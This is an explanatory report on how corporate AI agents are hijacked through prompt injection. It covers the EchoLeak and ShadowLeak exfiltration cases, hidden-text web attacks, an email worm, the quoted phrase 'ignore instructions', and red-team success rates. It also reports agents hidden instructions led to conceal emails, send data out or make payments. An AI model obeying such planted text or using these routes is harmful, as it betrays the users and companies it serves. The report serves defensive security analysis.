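# How corporate AI systems are compromised, and what happens when companies rely on them too early

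## What a company hands over when it deploys an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Without tools, a language model only produces text, and a person reads it and decides what to do. Companies have begun to remove that person from a growing number of tasks. They let agents sort mail, change software, answer customers and pay bills, and for each task they have to give the agent some access to the systems where the work happens.

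Most of the harm a corporate agent can do comes through that access. Sometimes an outsider takes control of the agent, and sometimes the agent makes a mistake on its own. How much the company loses depends a good deal on what it had connected to the agent.

### From language model to agent

A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as sending an email, querying a database or running a command. Tools sit outside the model. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes an "agent wrapper", an ordinary program between the model and everything else. The wrapper sends the model a request, with a list and description of the available tools. When the model outputs a tool request, the wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. The user may not see these steps.

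A manufacturer that receives its invoices by email might set up an accounts-payable agent to handle them. The agent has three tools, which let it read the mailbox suppliers write to, look up invoices and purchase orders in the accounting system, and release payments from the company's bank account. A supplier writes to ask why invoice 4471 is still open.

1. The wrapper puts together the company's standing instructions (pay any invoice that matches an approved order), the descriptions of the tools and the supplier's email, and sends all of it to the model.
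2. The model outputs a short structured text that names the lookup tool and the number 4471.
3. The wrapper recognises the request, runs the lookup and adds the result to the text: $8,200, order approved, goods received, payment overdue.
4. From this longer text the model produces a request for the payment tool, with an amount and an account number.
5. The wrapper passes the request to the bank, the bank moves the money, and the confirmation joins the text. The model outputs a note for the accounts department, and the cycle ends.

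In step 4 the model only produces a line of text, as it would in a chat, and the wrapper turns that line into a transfer. Rescorla concludes that a harmful action by an agent is essentially the same fault as a bad answer from a chatbot. Both are incorrect output, but the agent's output goes to a tool instead of a reader. If that is right, agents are unlikely to stop taking wrong actions much before chatbots stop giving wrong answers.

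The context window is all the text the model has when it produces its next output, whoever wrote it. By step 4, the window holds the company's instructions, an email from a stranger and a database record. Markers separate these parts, but as Rescorla explains, the model receives them as effectively a single stream, and the markers do not reliably keep the instructions apart from the material they apply to. Prompt injection, text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions, exploits this weakness.

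The bank would refuse the payment tool without a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a computer system. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, warns developers about "hidden context", the instructions and tool descriptions that a model receives but that users are not supposed to see. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, developers should assume that outsiders can discover this text and should keep credentials out of it. This is sound advice, but it protects only against theft of the credential. Someone who can influence the model's output in step 4 can use the bank credential without seeing it.

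Many agents also have a stored memory. The context window starts afresh with each new task, so the wrapper saves notes and copies the relevant ones back in later. The accounts-payable agent might keep a note that one supplier always bills in two instalments. Some companies also have the wrapper fetch passages from internal documents, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In both cases the model receives text written before the current task, and a false note may remain stored for months before it has any effect.

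Adding a tool to an agent takes little work. Rescorla notes that each tool comes with its own description, so nobody has to adapt the model. A developer can take an afternoon to give the accounts-payable agent a tool that also lets it update suppliers' bank details. Working out what the agent could do by combining the new tool with the other three is likely to take longer, and is easier to skip.

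### Steered from outside, or wrong unaided

Suppose a thief sends the supplier mailbox an email containing a passage in an invisible font. In that passage, the thief claims that the supplier has changed banks and directs all open payments to a new account. The agent then sends the money to the thief's account.

Suppose nobody attacks the agent. A supplier notices a typo in an invoice's reference number and sends a corrected copy. The agent treats the copies as separate invoices and pays both.

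Specialists usually class the theft as an AI security problem and the double payment as an AI safety problem. Rescorla traces both to the same cause: even the designers of AI systems can't reliably predict how they will behave. Training shapes a model's behaviour without fixing it, so a model can respond differently to a slight variation on a familiar input, or even to the same input given twice. Attackers make this worse by designing inputs to trigger failures. Rescorla also counts a malicious model or model provider among the sources of misbehaviour. For the company that deploys the agent, this is another outside threat, but one with much more direct access to the system.

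In both stories, the agent sends the money through the payment tool, using the company's own credential. Without that tool, the hidden passage could at worst have produced a misleading note to a clerk. Rescorla therefore recommends that anyone analysing an agent treat the model as maximally malicious, so that the capabilities granted to the agent become the main limit on the damage. This advice applies even to a double payment, because developers cannot currently make a model fully resistant to injected instructions and no company can be sure that its staff will always give unambiguous ones, so nobody can promise that the model will behave well.

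Rescorla points out a gap in the argument. Restricting an agent's actions does not prevent harm from the answer itself, as when hidden text in a research paper leads a model to recommend the paper. If the accounts-payable agent only advised a clerk on what to pay, and the clerk had stopped checking, the company would in effect have given the agent the authority to pay, even though the clerk still formally held it.

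The size of the loss then depends on the agent's reach, whether its actions can be reversed, and how long the problem goes unnoticed. In an invented example, an agent releases 60 payments each working day, averaging $4,000, and sends one in 200 to the wrong place. If the company reconciles its accounts every 20 working days, the agent will have made 1,200 payments by then, including about six wrong ones totaling $24,000. Daily reconciliation would cut the expected loss before discovery to $1,200. An attacker, however, can seek payments much larger than the average. If the tool permits payments of up to $50,000 and the attacker obtains one at that limit each day, the company loses $1 million over the same 20 days. Earlier detection helps in both cases, but a cap on payment size reduces losses from theft far more than losses from error.

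These losses are smaller when the agent's action can be reversed. The supplier will probably return the duplicate payment, and the bank may recover part of the theft if the company calls soon enough. The company can't reduce its loss this way if a customer list has gone to a stranger, or if the agent has deleted a ledger that nobody had backed up.

### The confused deputy and excessive agency

Security engineers had a name for part of this problem, the "confused deputy", long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form that a computer can execute, and have it write debugging information to any file they named. The compiler also recorded usage statistics for Tymshare in a file in its own directory,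 so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing authority it legitimately holds. According to Hardy, the fault was that the compiler ran with authority from both the customer who started it and the company that had licensed it, but could not mark which one it was using for a given file. He could not blame the code, which had been correct until Tymshare added the licence. He did not think a list of forbidden file names would help either, because someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

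The accounts-payable agent closely follows the same pattern. The supplier's email provides an account number, the company provides the authority to pay, and the bank checks only the authority. An agent that could only read the mailbox could have run for a year without incident, then become dangerous when the company added the payment tool. Hardy's remedy was to give the program a single reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Similarly, the payment tool would accept a reference to an approved supplier's record instead of a free-form account number. This is one way to design permissions around the task.

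The comparison is imperfect because an agent appears easier to mislead than Hardy's compiler. A customer could mislead the compiler only through the file name, but any sentence in an agent's context window may mislead it.

The duplicate invoice, where nobody supplied a misleading request, is a case of "excessive agency" rather than a confused deputy. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the malfunction. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, and the accounts-payable agent could easily have all three. Its mailbox tool may also be able to send and delete messages, because the developer picked a ready-made one (functionality). Its lookup tool may connect to the accounting database under an identity that can alter records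 as well as read them (permissions). It releases payments without asking anyone (autonomy). OWASP also recommends activity logs and limits on the number of actions in a given period, which do not prevent a bad action but give staff a chance to notice it before the damage grows.

The word "excessive" can mislead, though, because OWASP measures excess against what the application needs for its intended operation. An agent that pays invoices needs permission to send money, so a company could remove every surplus permission and the agent could still pay the wrong account. Rescorla describes this as a trade-off, since the same capabilities make an agent useful and dangerous.

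Excessive agency rose from sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models to third in the 2026 edition, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. For the new edition, OWASP tested expert opinion against thousands of recorded incidents. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert opinion and incident data align most clearly on this risk. Zenity backs the list, so his statement carries less weight than the incident data would.

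### How many companies have deployed agents

The consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share stayed at about 22 percent among smaller organisations. The survey defines agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, which fits the accounts-payable example.

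The 40 percent figure is based on people's accounts of their employers. McKinsey collected 1,719 responses online from 97 countries in May and June 2026, 595 of them from the large organisations, and weighted them by each country's share of world output. A company counts as "scaling" agents if it has moved beyond experiments and pilots in at least one function. Agents had gone furthest in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, but even there only about one respondent in ten reported them at scale. So the 40 percent does not mean that two in five large companies have agents spending money.

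The US Census Bureau asks a much broader question and has a much better sample. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees, split into six groups that are each surveyed once every 12 weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10 percent for the months in which the Bureau added detailed questions on AI. The share of all US businesses using AI rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. For firms with 250 or more employees, Willison calculates an average of 40.7 percent over the six latest surveys in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

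That last figure is close to McKinsey's 40 percent only by coincidence. The Bureau counts any use of AI in any business function, even drafting advertisements with a chatbot. Older Census figures are lower partly because the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Bureau's headline rate also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by employment instead, which raises the share for the winter of 2025–26 from 18 to 32 percent.

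*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms were actively using AI, a figure that again covers AI of any kind. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

In August 2026, the bank Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its US training programme for small-business owners, a group that does not represent small businesses in general. Of the owners who used AI, 86 percent used stand-alone chatbots and 18 percent used agents (The Tribune, *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*, 2026). About 74 percent of the AI users had no formal policy on how employees may use AI (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

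## Instructions hidden in what the AI reads

A prompt injection is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect if he puts it in material the model will read. The thief who hid a passage in an email to the accounts-payable agent used an indirect injection. Someone typing to a company's chatbot can reach only what the company has made available to users like him, and the usual harm is that a customer talks the chatbot into making an unwise promise. An indirect injection is generally more dangerous because the attacker can use an agent that already has an employee's access, without needing his own account.

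The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he complains that many developers now take it to mean jailbreaking, which is persuading a model to break its safety rules. They then ignore it because they think a rude or dangerous answer would embarrass the model's vendor rather than them.

### From a web page to a tool call

Suppose an employee asks an agent to compare three packaging suppliers, one of which is dishonest. The agent can browse the web and search the company's shared files.

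1. The dishonest supplier adds a passage to its own website in type too small to see. The passage is an instruction to look up what the customer pays now and to open a page on the supplier's site with those prices in the address.
2. The agent finds the website during its ordinary search. The wrapper passes the page to the model as plain text, so the tiny type now looks like all the rest.
3. The model treats the passage as an instruction and outputs a request to search the shared files. The wrapper runs the search and adds the contract prices to the context window.
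4. The model requests the page, with the prices in its address. The supplier's server records every address that anyone requests, and so it records the prices.
5. The model writes the comparison, and the employee reads a sensible answer.

The company had allowed every tool call here, and nobody stole a password or installed malware. The supplier only had to hide the text from people. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), attackers shrink text to a single pixel, make it nearly transparent, or put it in page comments and metadata that browsers don't display.

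*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of these attacks. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper describes how an outsider's text can reach a model through a web page, an email, or a snippet that a user copies and pastes without reading. The planted text can also be a short instruction to fetch a longer text from elsewhere.

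The team tried this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding instructions in the HTML comments of web pages stored on their own computers and opening the pages beside the chat. In one test, the hidden text told Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't say how. A researcher posing as a journalist asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about his plans and his work, and then asked whether he wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered him a link that ended with the letters of that name scrambled. At the time, Bing Chat would end a session if the user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page.

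These attacks were demonstrations, and the paper gives no success rates. For attacks that needed email or an address book, the team built a mock application whose tools returned prepared content. An attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was much less effective when the team embedded it in a larger program.

One of the mock attacks was a worm, which copies itself from victim to victim. An agent reads an email containing an instruction to forward it to everyone in the address book, and any agent that reads the forwarded copy may do the same. The worm's spread depends on how many more agents each hijacked agent captures. In an invented example, a hijacked agent writes to 200 contacts, 10 percent of them use an agent that can send mail unsupervised, and 20 percent of those agents follow the instruction. Each hijacking then causes 200 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4 more on average, and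 the fifth round alone captures about 1,000 agents, or fewer if address books overlap. If only 1 percent of contacts let an agent send mail unsupervised, each hijacking causes an average of 0.4 more and the worm dies out. The spread therefore depends at least as much on how companies set up their agents as on how often the models follow malicious instructions.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

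Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar, older attack on databases. Many web pages put what a visitor types into a database command written in a language called SQL. If a page looks up orders by surname and its code pastes the surname into the command unchanged, a visitor can type a surname followed by more SQL, and the database will run that too.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a blank where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it can only compare the visitor's text with the surnames on file. This works however cleverly the text is written, and nobody has to recognise it as an attack.

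A language model has no such blank. It predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the whole stream of text, commands and data alike. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security staff against treating the two as the same problem. His example is recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve it for interview, and the model processes it together with the recruiter's own instruction. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

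Developers can partly defend against these attacks by training models to give priority to the operator's instructions, labeling outside text as data, or running a filter that looks for attacks. David C accepts that some of these measures make attacks harder, but in his view they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He is especially wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording. Google's security staff take a similar view of their own products. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The next section covers measurements of how well the partial defenses work.

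The argument depends on how current models work, so it might not apply to a different kind of model. Engineers could repair the compiler in Hardy's confused deputy example, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Much like Rescorla, he therefore advises companies deploying an agent today to plan for the worst that the agent's tools allow. If a company can't accept that risk, he suggests, the task may not suit a language model.

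He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Developers built databases into all kinds of websites before most of them had dealt with this attack, which peaked around 2010. Safer defaults came only after about a decade of breaches. He thinks companies now adding models to their software understand the risk about as poorly, and that this time there is no fix for them to adopt.

### EchoLeak

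In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. They could extract a company's internal documents by sending one email to an employee. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

Only employees can use a company's Copilot, so the attacker could not type anything to it. But Copilot answers questions by retrieving whatever seems relevant from the employee's work data. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, lists among its sources stored files, internal websites, Teams chat history and the employee's mailbox, which also receives mail from strangers.

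Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it with an email that was written as if to the employee and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Ravia points out that the text could pass for ordinary instructions to a colleague, and a filter that blocked all such text would block a good part of office email.

Copilot also had to retrieve the email. Retrieval systems commonly turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. An email on one subject would therefore come up only for questions near that subject. Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections headed as guides to onboarding, leave of absence and other everyday matters, and repeated the instructions in each section. They did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked internally, but in their tests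 Copilot retrieved the email for questions on a range of topics.

Getting the data out took the most work, since Copilot could not send email. The instructions were to find the most sensitive information in the context window and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot deleted links to outside sites from its answers, but it missed links written in a rarer notation. That notation also works for images, which a browser loads without waiting for a click. The browser would accept images only from a list of approved sites, but the researchers found a Microsoft Teams address on the list that would fetch any other address on request. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server, using the address that contained the sensitive information.

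The email also contained an instruction never to mention the email. An employee who asked Copilot about parental leave would have seen an answer and perhaps a broken image.

Aim Labs reported all this to Microsoft privately. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft began work on a fix in April and completed it in May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies published on 11 June. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have stopped the attack during the roughly four months before the fix.

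Nobody appears to have been harmed. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that no one had exploited the flaw, and Aim Labs knew of no affected customer. Microsoft ran the service and was in the best position to look for traces. Outsiders have to rely on its statement, though nothing in the published record contradicts it.

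*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 on the usual ten-point scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classes the flaw as "command injection". Command injection is closely related to SQL injection, which David C thinks is a misleading comparison.

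Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system, which is a strong word for a flaw that researchers reported and nobody is known to have used. The general method was already known. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an email attack on the same product that was reported in February 2024 and that Microsoft fixed that July. In that attack, Copilot collected the data and put it in a link, which the employee had to click. EchoLeak's main advance was removing the click, because training staff to be careful with links doesn't help if the attack works without one being clicked.

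Reddy and Gujral also argue that strictly separating trusted from untrusted text could have blocked EchoLeak. They suggest, for example, putting tags around outside text and instructing the model never to follow commands inside them. This seems worth doing, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow that instruction. By contrast, the weaknesses in Copilot's link filter and list of approved sites were ordinary software flaws, which programmers can fix permanently once they know of them.

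### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

EchoLeak required Copilot to have access to private documents, exposure to mail from strangers, and a way to send data to an outside server. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. If Copilot had been unable to read internal files, the attacker could have stolen little. If it had never read outside mail, the instructions would not have reached it. If the browser had not loaded images from outside servers, the secret would have stayed in the chat window.

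The means of getting data out is the easiest to overlook. In early 2025, data could leave Copilot through the way it displayed answers. A manager reviewing its tools might have missed this because none of them sent messages. Willison counts any web request as a possible way out for data, including loading an image or offering the user a link.

Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. His longer list runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT's browsing agent in February 2025, and includes Google Bard, Amazon Q, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the attack used to send data out. The model remained as open to injected instructions as before, so the attack would work again if someone found a new route out of the same product.

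Later demonstrations sent data out by different routes. ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to the user's Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the agent made this visit from the provider's servers, so it might not show up in the user's browser or in monitoring on company machines. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated controlled tests. The security firm PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's programming environment, with a web page posing as an integration guide. According to Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, text in one-pixel type led the agent to gather credentials and code from the developer's workspace and send them out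 through its own browser.

A vendor can block the ways data can leave its own product, but it can do much less for a customer who assembles an agent from parts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers. One tool may read the company's files, another the web, and a third may post to an outside service, creating a dangerous combination that no single supplier built. Willison also cites a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that had all three properties by itself. It could read public bug reports that anyone may file, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

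The trifecta is a test for data theft, and an agent can pass it and still be unsafe. Untrusted content and one powerful tool are enough for other kinds of harm, such as redirecting payments. The thief who redirected payments from the accounts-payable agent didn't need private documents, only an agent that would read his email and could move money.

### How much of this happens outside laboratories

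Almost every case so far has been a demonstration, in which researchers attack a system to show that it can fail. A case counts as an attempt when someone has placed hostile text where other people's agents may read it. It counts as a confirmed loss only when an investigator has found a victim and traced the missing money or data back to such text.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a large-scale search for prompt injection attempts on public web pages. Its researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages, mostly in English. They searched for phrases common in prompt injections, such as variations on "ignore instructions". Most of the hits were false alarms from pages explaining prompt injection. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to filter out passages that fit the rest of the page, and people checked what remained.

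Much of what they found was fairly harmless. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes one site with a hidden instruction to tweet like a bird. Other site authors wanted AI summaries to include some context, or assistants to recommend their business above its competitors. Some wanted AI systems to stay away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

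The malicious group contained a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and attributed most of them to individuals experimenting or playing pranks. It saw no significant use of the more advanced theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. It judged the attacks unsophisticated overall, but the malicious category had grown by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

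That 32 percent rise is hard to interpret. Google gives no count, so the rise could be from a very small base. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for differences in snapshot size. If pranksters wrote much of the malicious category, pranks may account for part of the rise.

The finding of low sophistication has a different weakness. Google searched for known phrases, so its scan can show that careless attackers are active on the open web but would probably miss careful ones. The EchoLeak email contained none of those phrases because Aim Labs had written it to read like office mail. The scan also did not cover email, the channel EchoLeak used, or most social media.

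In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search for telltale phrases, and it was more alarmed than Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes ten examples from live sites. One contained a PayPal link, a fixed sum of $5,000 and full payment steps, and Forcepoint took this detail as a sign that its author meant it for immediate use. Like Google, Forcepoint found no sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but it did find the same templates on several domains, which suggested to its researchers that people were sharing tools. The intent seems clear enough in the PayPal case, but the report doesn't name any agent that made the payment.

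Three months later another security company, Zscaler, found a site that came closer to a working fraud. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a page offering a fake add-on for the programming language Python, stuffed with keywords so that it would rank high in searches. Human visitors saw a demand for payment for a "developer key". Agents also received hidden steps for paying the fee in cryptocurrency, including code for the transfer. The fee was 0.0012 ether, a few dollars at most. Zscaler suspects that the page's author kept it low to stay within agents' spending limits. A cap on payment size would have helped the accounts-payable agent a great deal, but it does little against a thief who takes $3 from each of many victims.

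Zscaler then gave an agent a browser and a payment tool in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and ran it on the page with 26 models. Four of them made the payment. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but no payment that matched the sum on the page. Even a matching payment would not have shown that an AI agent sent it, because the attacker also used the page to ask people for money. Zscaler also linked the attacker to ten code repositories tied to similar sites, which suggests the page was part of a business rather than a prank.

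Criminals seem to be taking more interest. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that they were developing injection tools to use against AI agents. The security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP, counted together, rose by 67 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026), while all AI-related discussion rose by 45 percent. But the count doesn't distinguish criminals who want to hijack a company's agent from those who want an agent of their own. Several of the forum posts Bitsight describes are plainly about criminals' own agents, including one that broke into a company's account on the note-taking service Notion.

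Researchers were meanwhile finding new ways to attack agents that work inside a browser. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four teams that broke AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One of them, Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, an assistant from the AI company Anthropic that can read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click came from the user, so another browser extension could forge one with six lines of code. If the user had switched on a mode called "Act without asking", the assistant would then read the data silently. This was again a demonstration, and the victim must first have installed a hostile extension. But because the attack used no hidden text, a filter that inspects web pages and emails for injected instructions would not have caught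 it.

None of these investigations traced a company's loss to instructions hidden in what its agent had read. Google says attackers have made little serious use of the method because they used to find it exotic and because hijacked systems often failed to carry out the harmful action. It expects both conditions to change as agents improve and attackers automate their work. Victims may also fail to notice the attacks. An employee who receives a normal answer has no reason to report anything, and after an attack like ShadowLeak the company's own machines may hold no record of the theft. To find out whether it has lost data this way, a company would need logs of what its agents read and which addresses they requested, including requests made from the provider's servers.

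## How often hijacking succeeds, and what training and filters achieve

Researchers measure how often hijacking succeeds by the attack success rate, the share of attempts under test conditions that achieve the attacker's goal. Nobody can say how often hijacking happens in practice, because there are no confirmed losses to count.

A hijacking success rate means little unless the reader knows how testers measured it. Some testers divide successes by all attempts. Others give the attacker 10 or 100 attempts at each task and report the share of tasks where at least one attempt succeeded, which produces a much higher figure for the same model. The rate also depends on whether testers replay a fixed list of old attacks or use adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence.

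### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, offered $40,000 in prizes to members of the public who could hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

In each scenario, the agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the participant could write part of something it was about to read, such as an email, a code comment or a web page. In one, a user asked the agent for a summary of urgent mail. The participant controlled a marketing email and had to use it to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of the summary.

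Besides getting the agent to do this, an attack usually had to stay concealed, meaning that the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. The organisers added this requirement because users tend to look only at the final answer. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model graded the answer.

The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, but nearly half of those did not count as successes because its answer failed the concealment test. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published shares imply harmful actions in about 2 percent of attempts. These higher figures are probably more relevant to a company whose agent can move money, because an honest summary of a bank transfer helps only if someone reads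 it in time to call the bank.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on "single-turn" vulnerability, where the attacker plants one text, the agent responds to it once, and the attacker cannot follow up. They call the rates an upper bound because the participants saw the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. A real attacker would first have to find out which tools the agent had and, say, the identifier of the email he wanted to hide. Gray Swan had also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models.

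A skilled attacker with the same information should do better than the average participant, so calling these rates an "upper bound" is too strong in one respect. The rates average over everyone who took part, including beginners, and over a lot of experimenting. Participants asked for a verdict on only about a quarter of their attempts, and 13 percent of those succeeded.

Anthropic proposed the competition, and its model came out best. The organisers hid the models' names from the participants, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, which reduces the risk that the competition favoured Anthropic.

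The organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the others, while attacks that had worked only on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds a template like this can use it against many companies, even if they use different models.

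### What a low rate means under repetition

An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 percent, an attacker has about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and at Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5 percent, about a 59 percent chance in ten.

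Real attempts are not independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. Gray Swan also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a separate benchmark of "very strong" attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, 4.7 percent of single attempts succeeded, and attackers reached 33.6 percent of their targets within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. The single-attempt rate is about nine times the competition's rate, probably because the competition also counted participants' failed experiments.

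Starting from 4.7 percent, the formula predicts 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. It overshoots because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. If half the tasks were impossible to break and attempts on the other half succeeded 9.4 percent of the time, the average would be 4.7 percent, but an attacker would never break more than half the tasks, however many attempts he made. A company with one agent can take little comfort from this, because it does not know which half its task belongs to.

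The formula underestimates how often an attacker succeeds if he learns from his failures. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker called PIMiner, which keeps a library of strategies with notes on when each one works. After practising on 20 of the Gray Swan scenarios, PIMiner made about ten attempts at each of the other 21. It succeeded in 43 percent of these 21 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62 percent against GPT-5.1 and 76 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

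Participants in the competition had succeeded in only 1.0 percent of their attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which by the formula gives a less than 10 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The comparison with PIMiner is rough, because PIMiner pursued each scenario systematically while many participants were trying things out. With 21 scenarios, a single one also changes the result by nearly five percentage points, but the gap is still too wide to be chance.

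Wang and colleagues also point out that many production agents are open source, so an attacker can build a close copy and practise on it. The company might then see only the attempt that works, so an alarm that goes off after 20 failed injections would not help.

SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes how the network equipment company Cisco tested 15 models against attackers who keep a conversation going, which the competition did not cover. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7 percent for single prompts to 24.7 percent for longer exchanges, and against Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.6 to 16.2 percent. Against three Amazon models, longer exchanges succeeded less often than single prompts. The attacker talked to the model directly in these tests, and the prohibited content included hate speech, so the figures measure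 something closer to jailbreaking than to hijacking an agent through its mail. They matter most for an agent that answers strangers, because an attacker can write to it again after seeing its reply.

### How training and filters work

Developers train models to resist injections by showing them injections. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe the usual procedure, called adversarial training.

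1. The developer builds simulated tasks, each with a user's request, some tools and a place where an attacker could plant text.
2. An attacking model writes injections and earns a reward whenever one of them hijacks the agent.
3. The developer collects the injections that worked.
4. The developer adjusts the agent's model on these examples, so that it becomes likelier to finish the user's task and less likely to do what the planted text asks.

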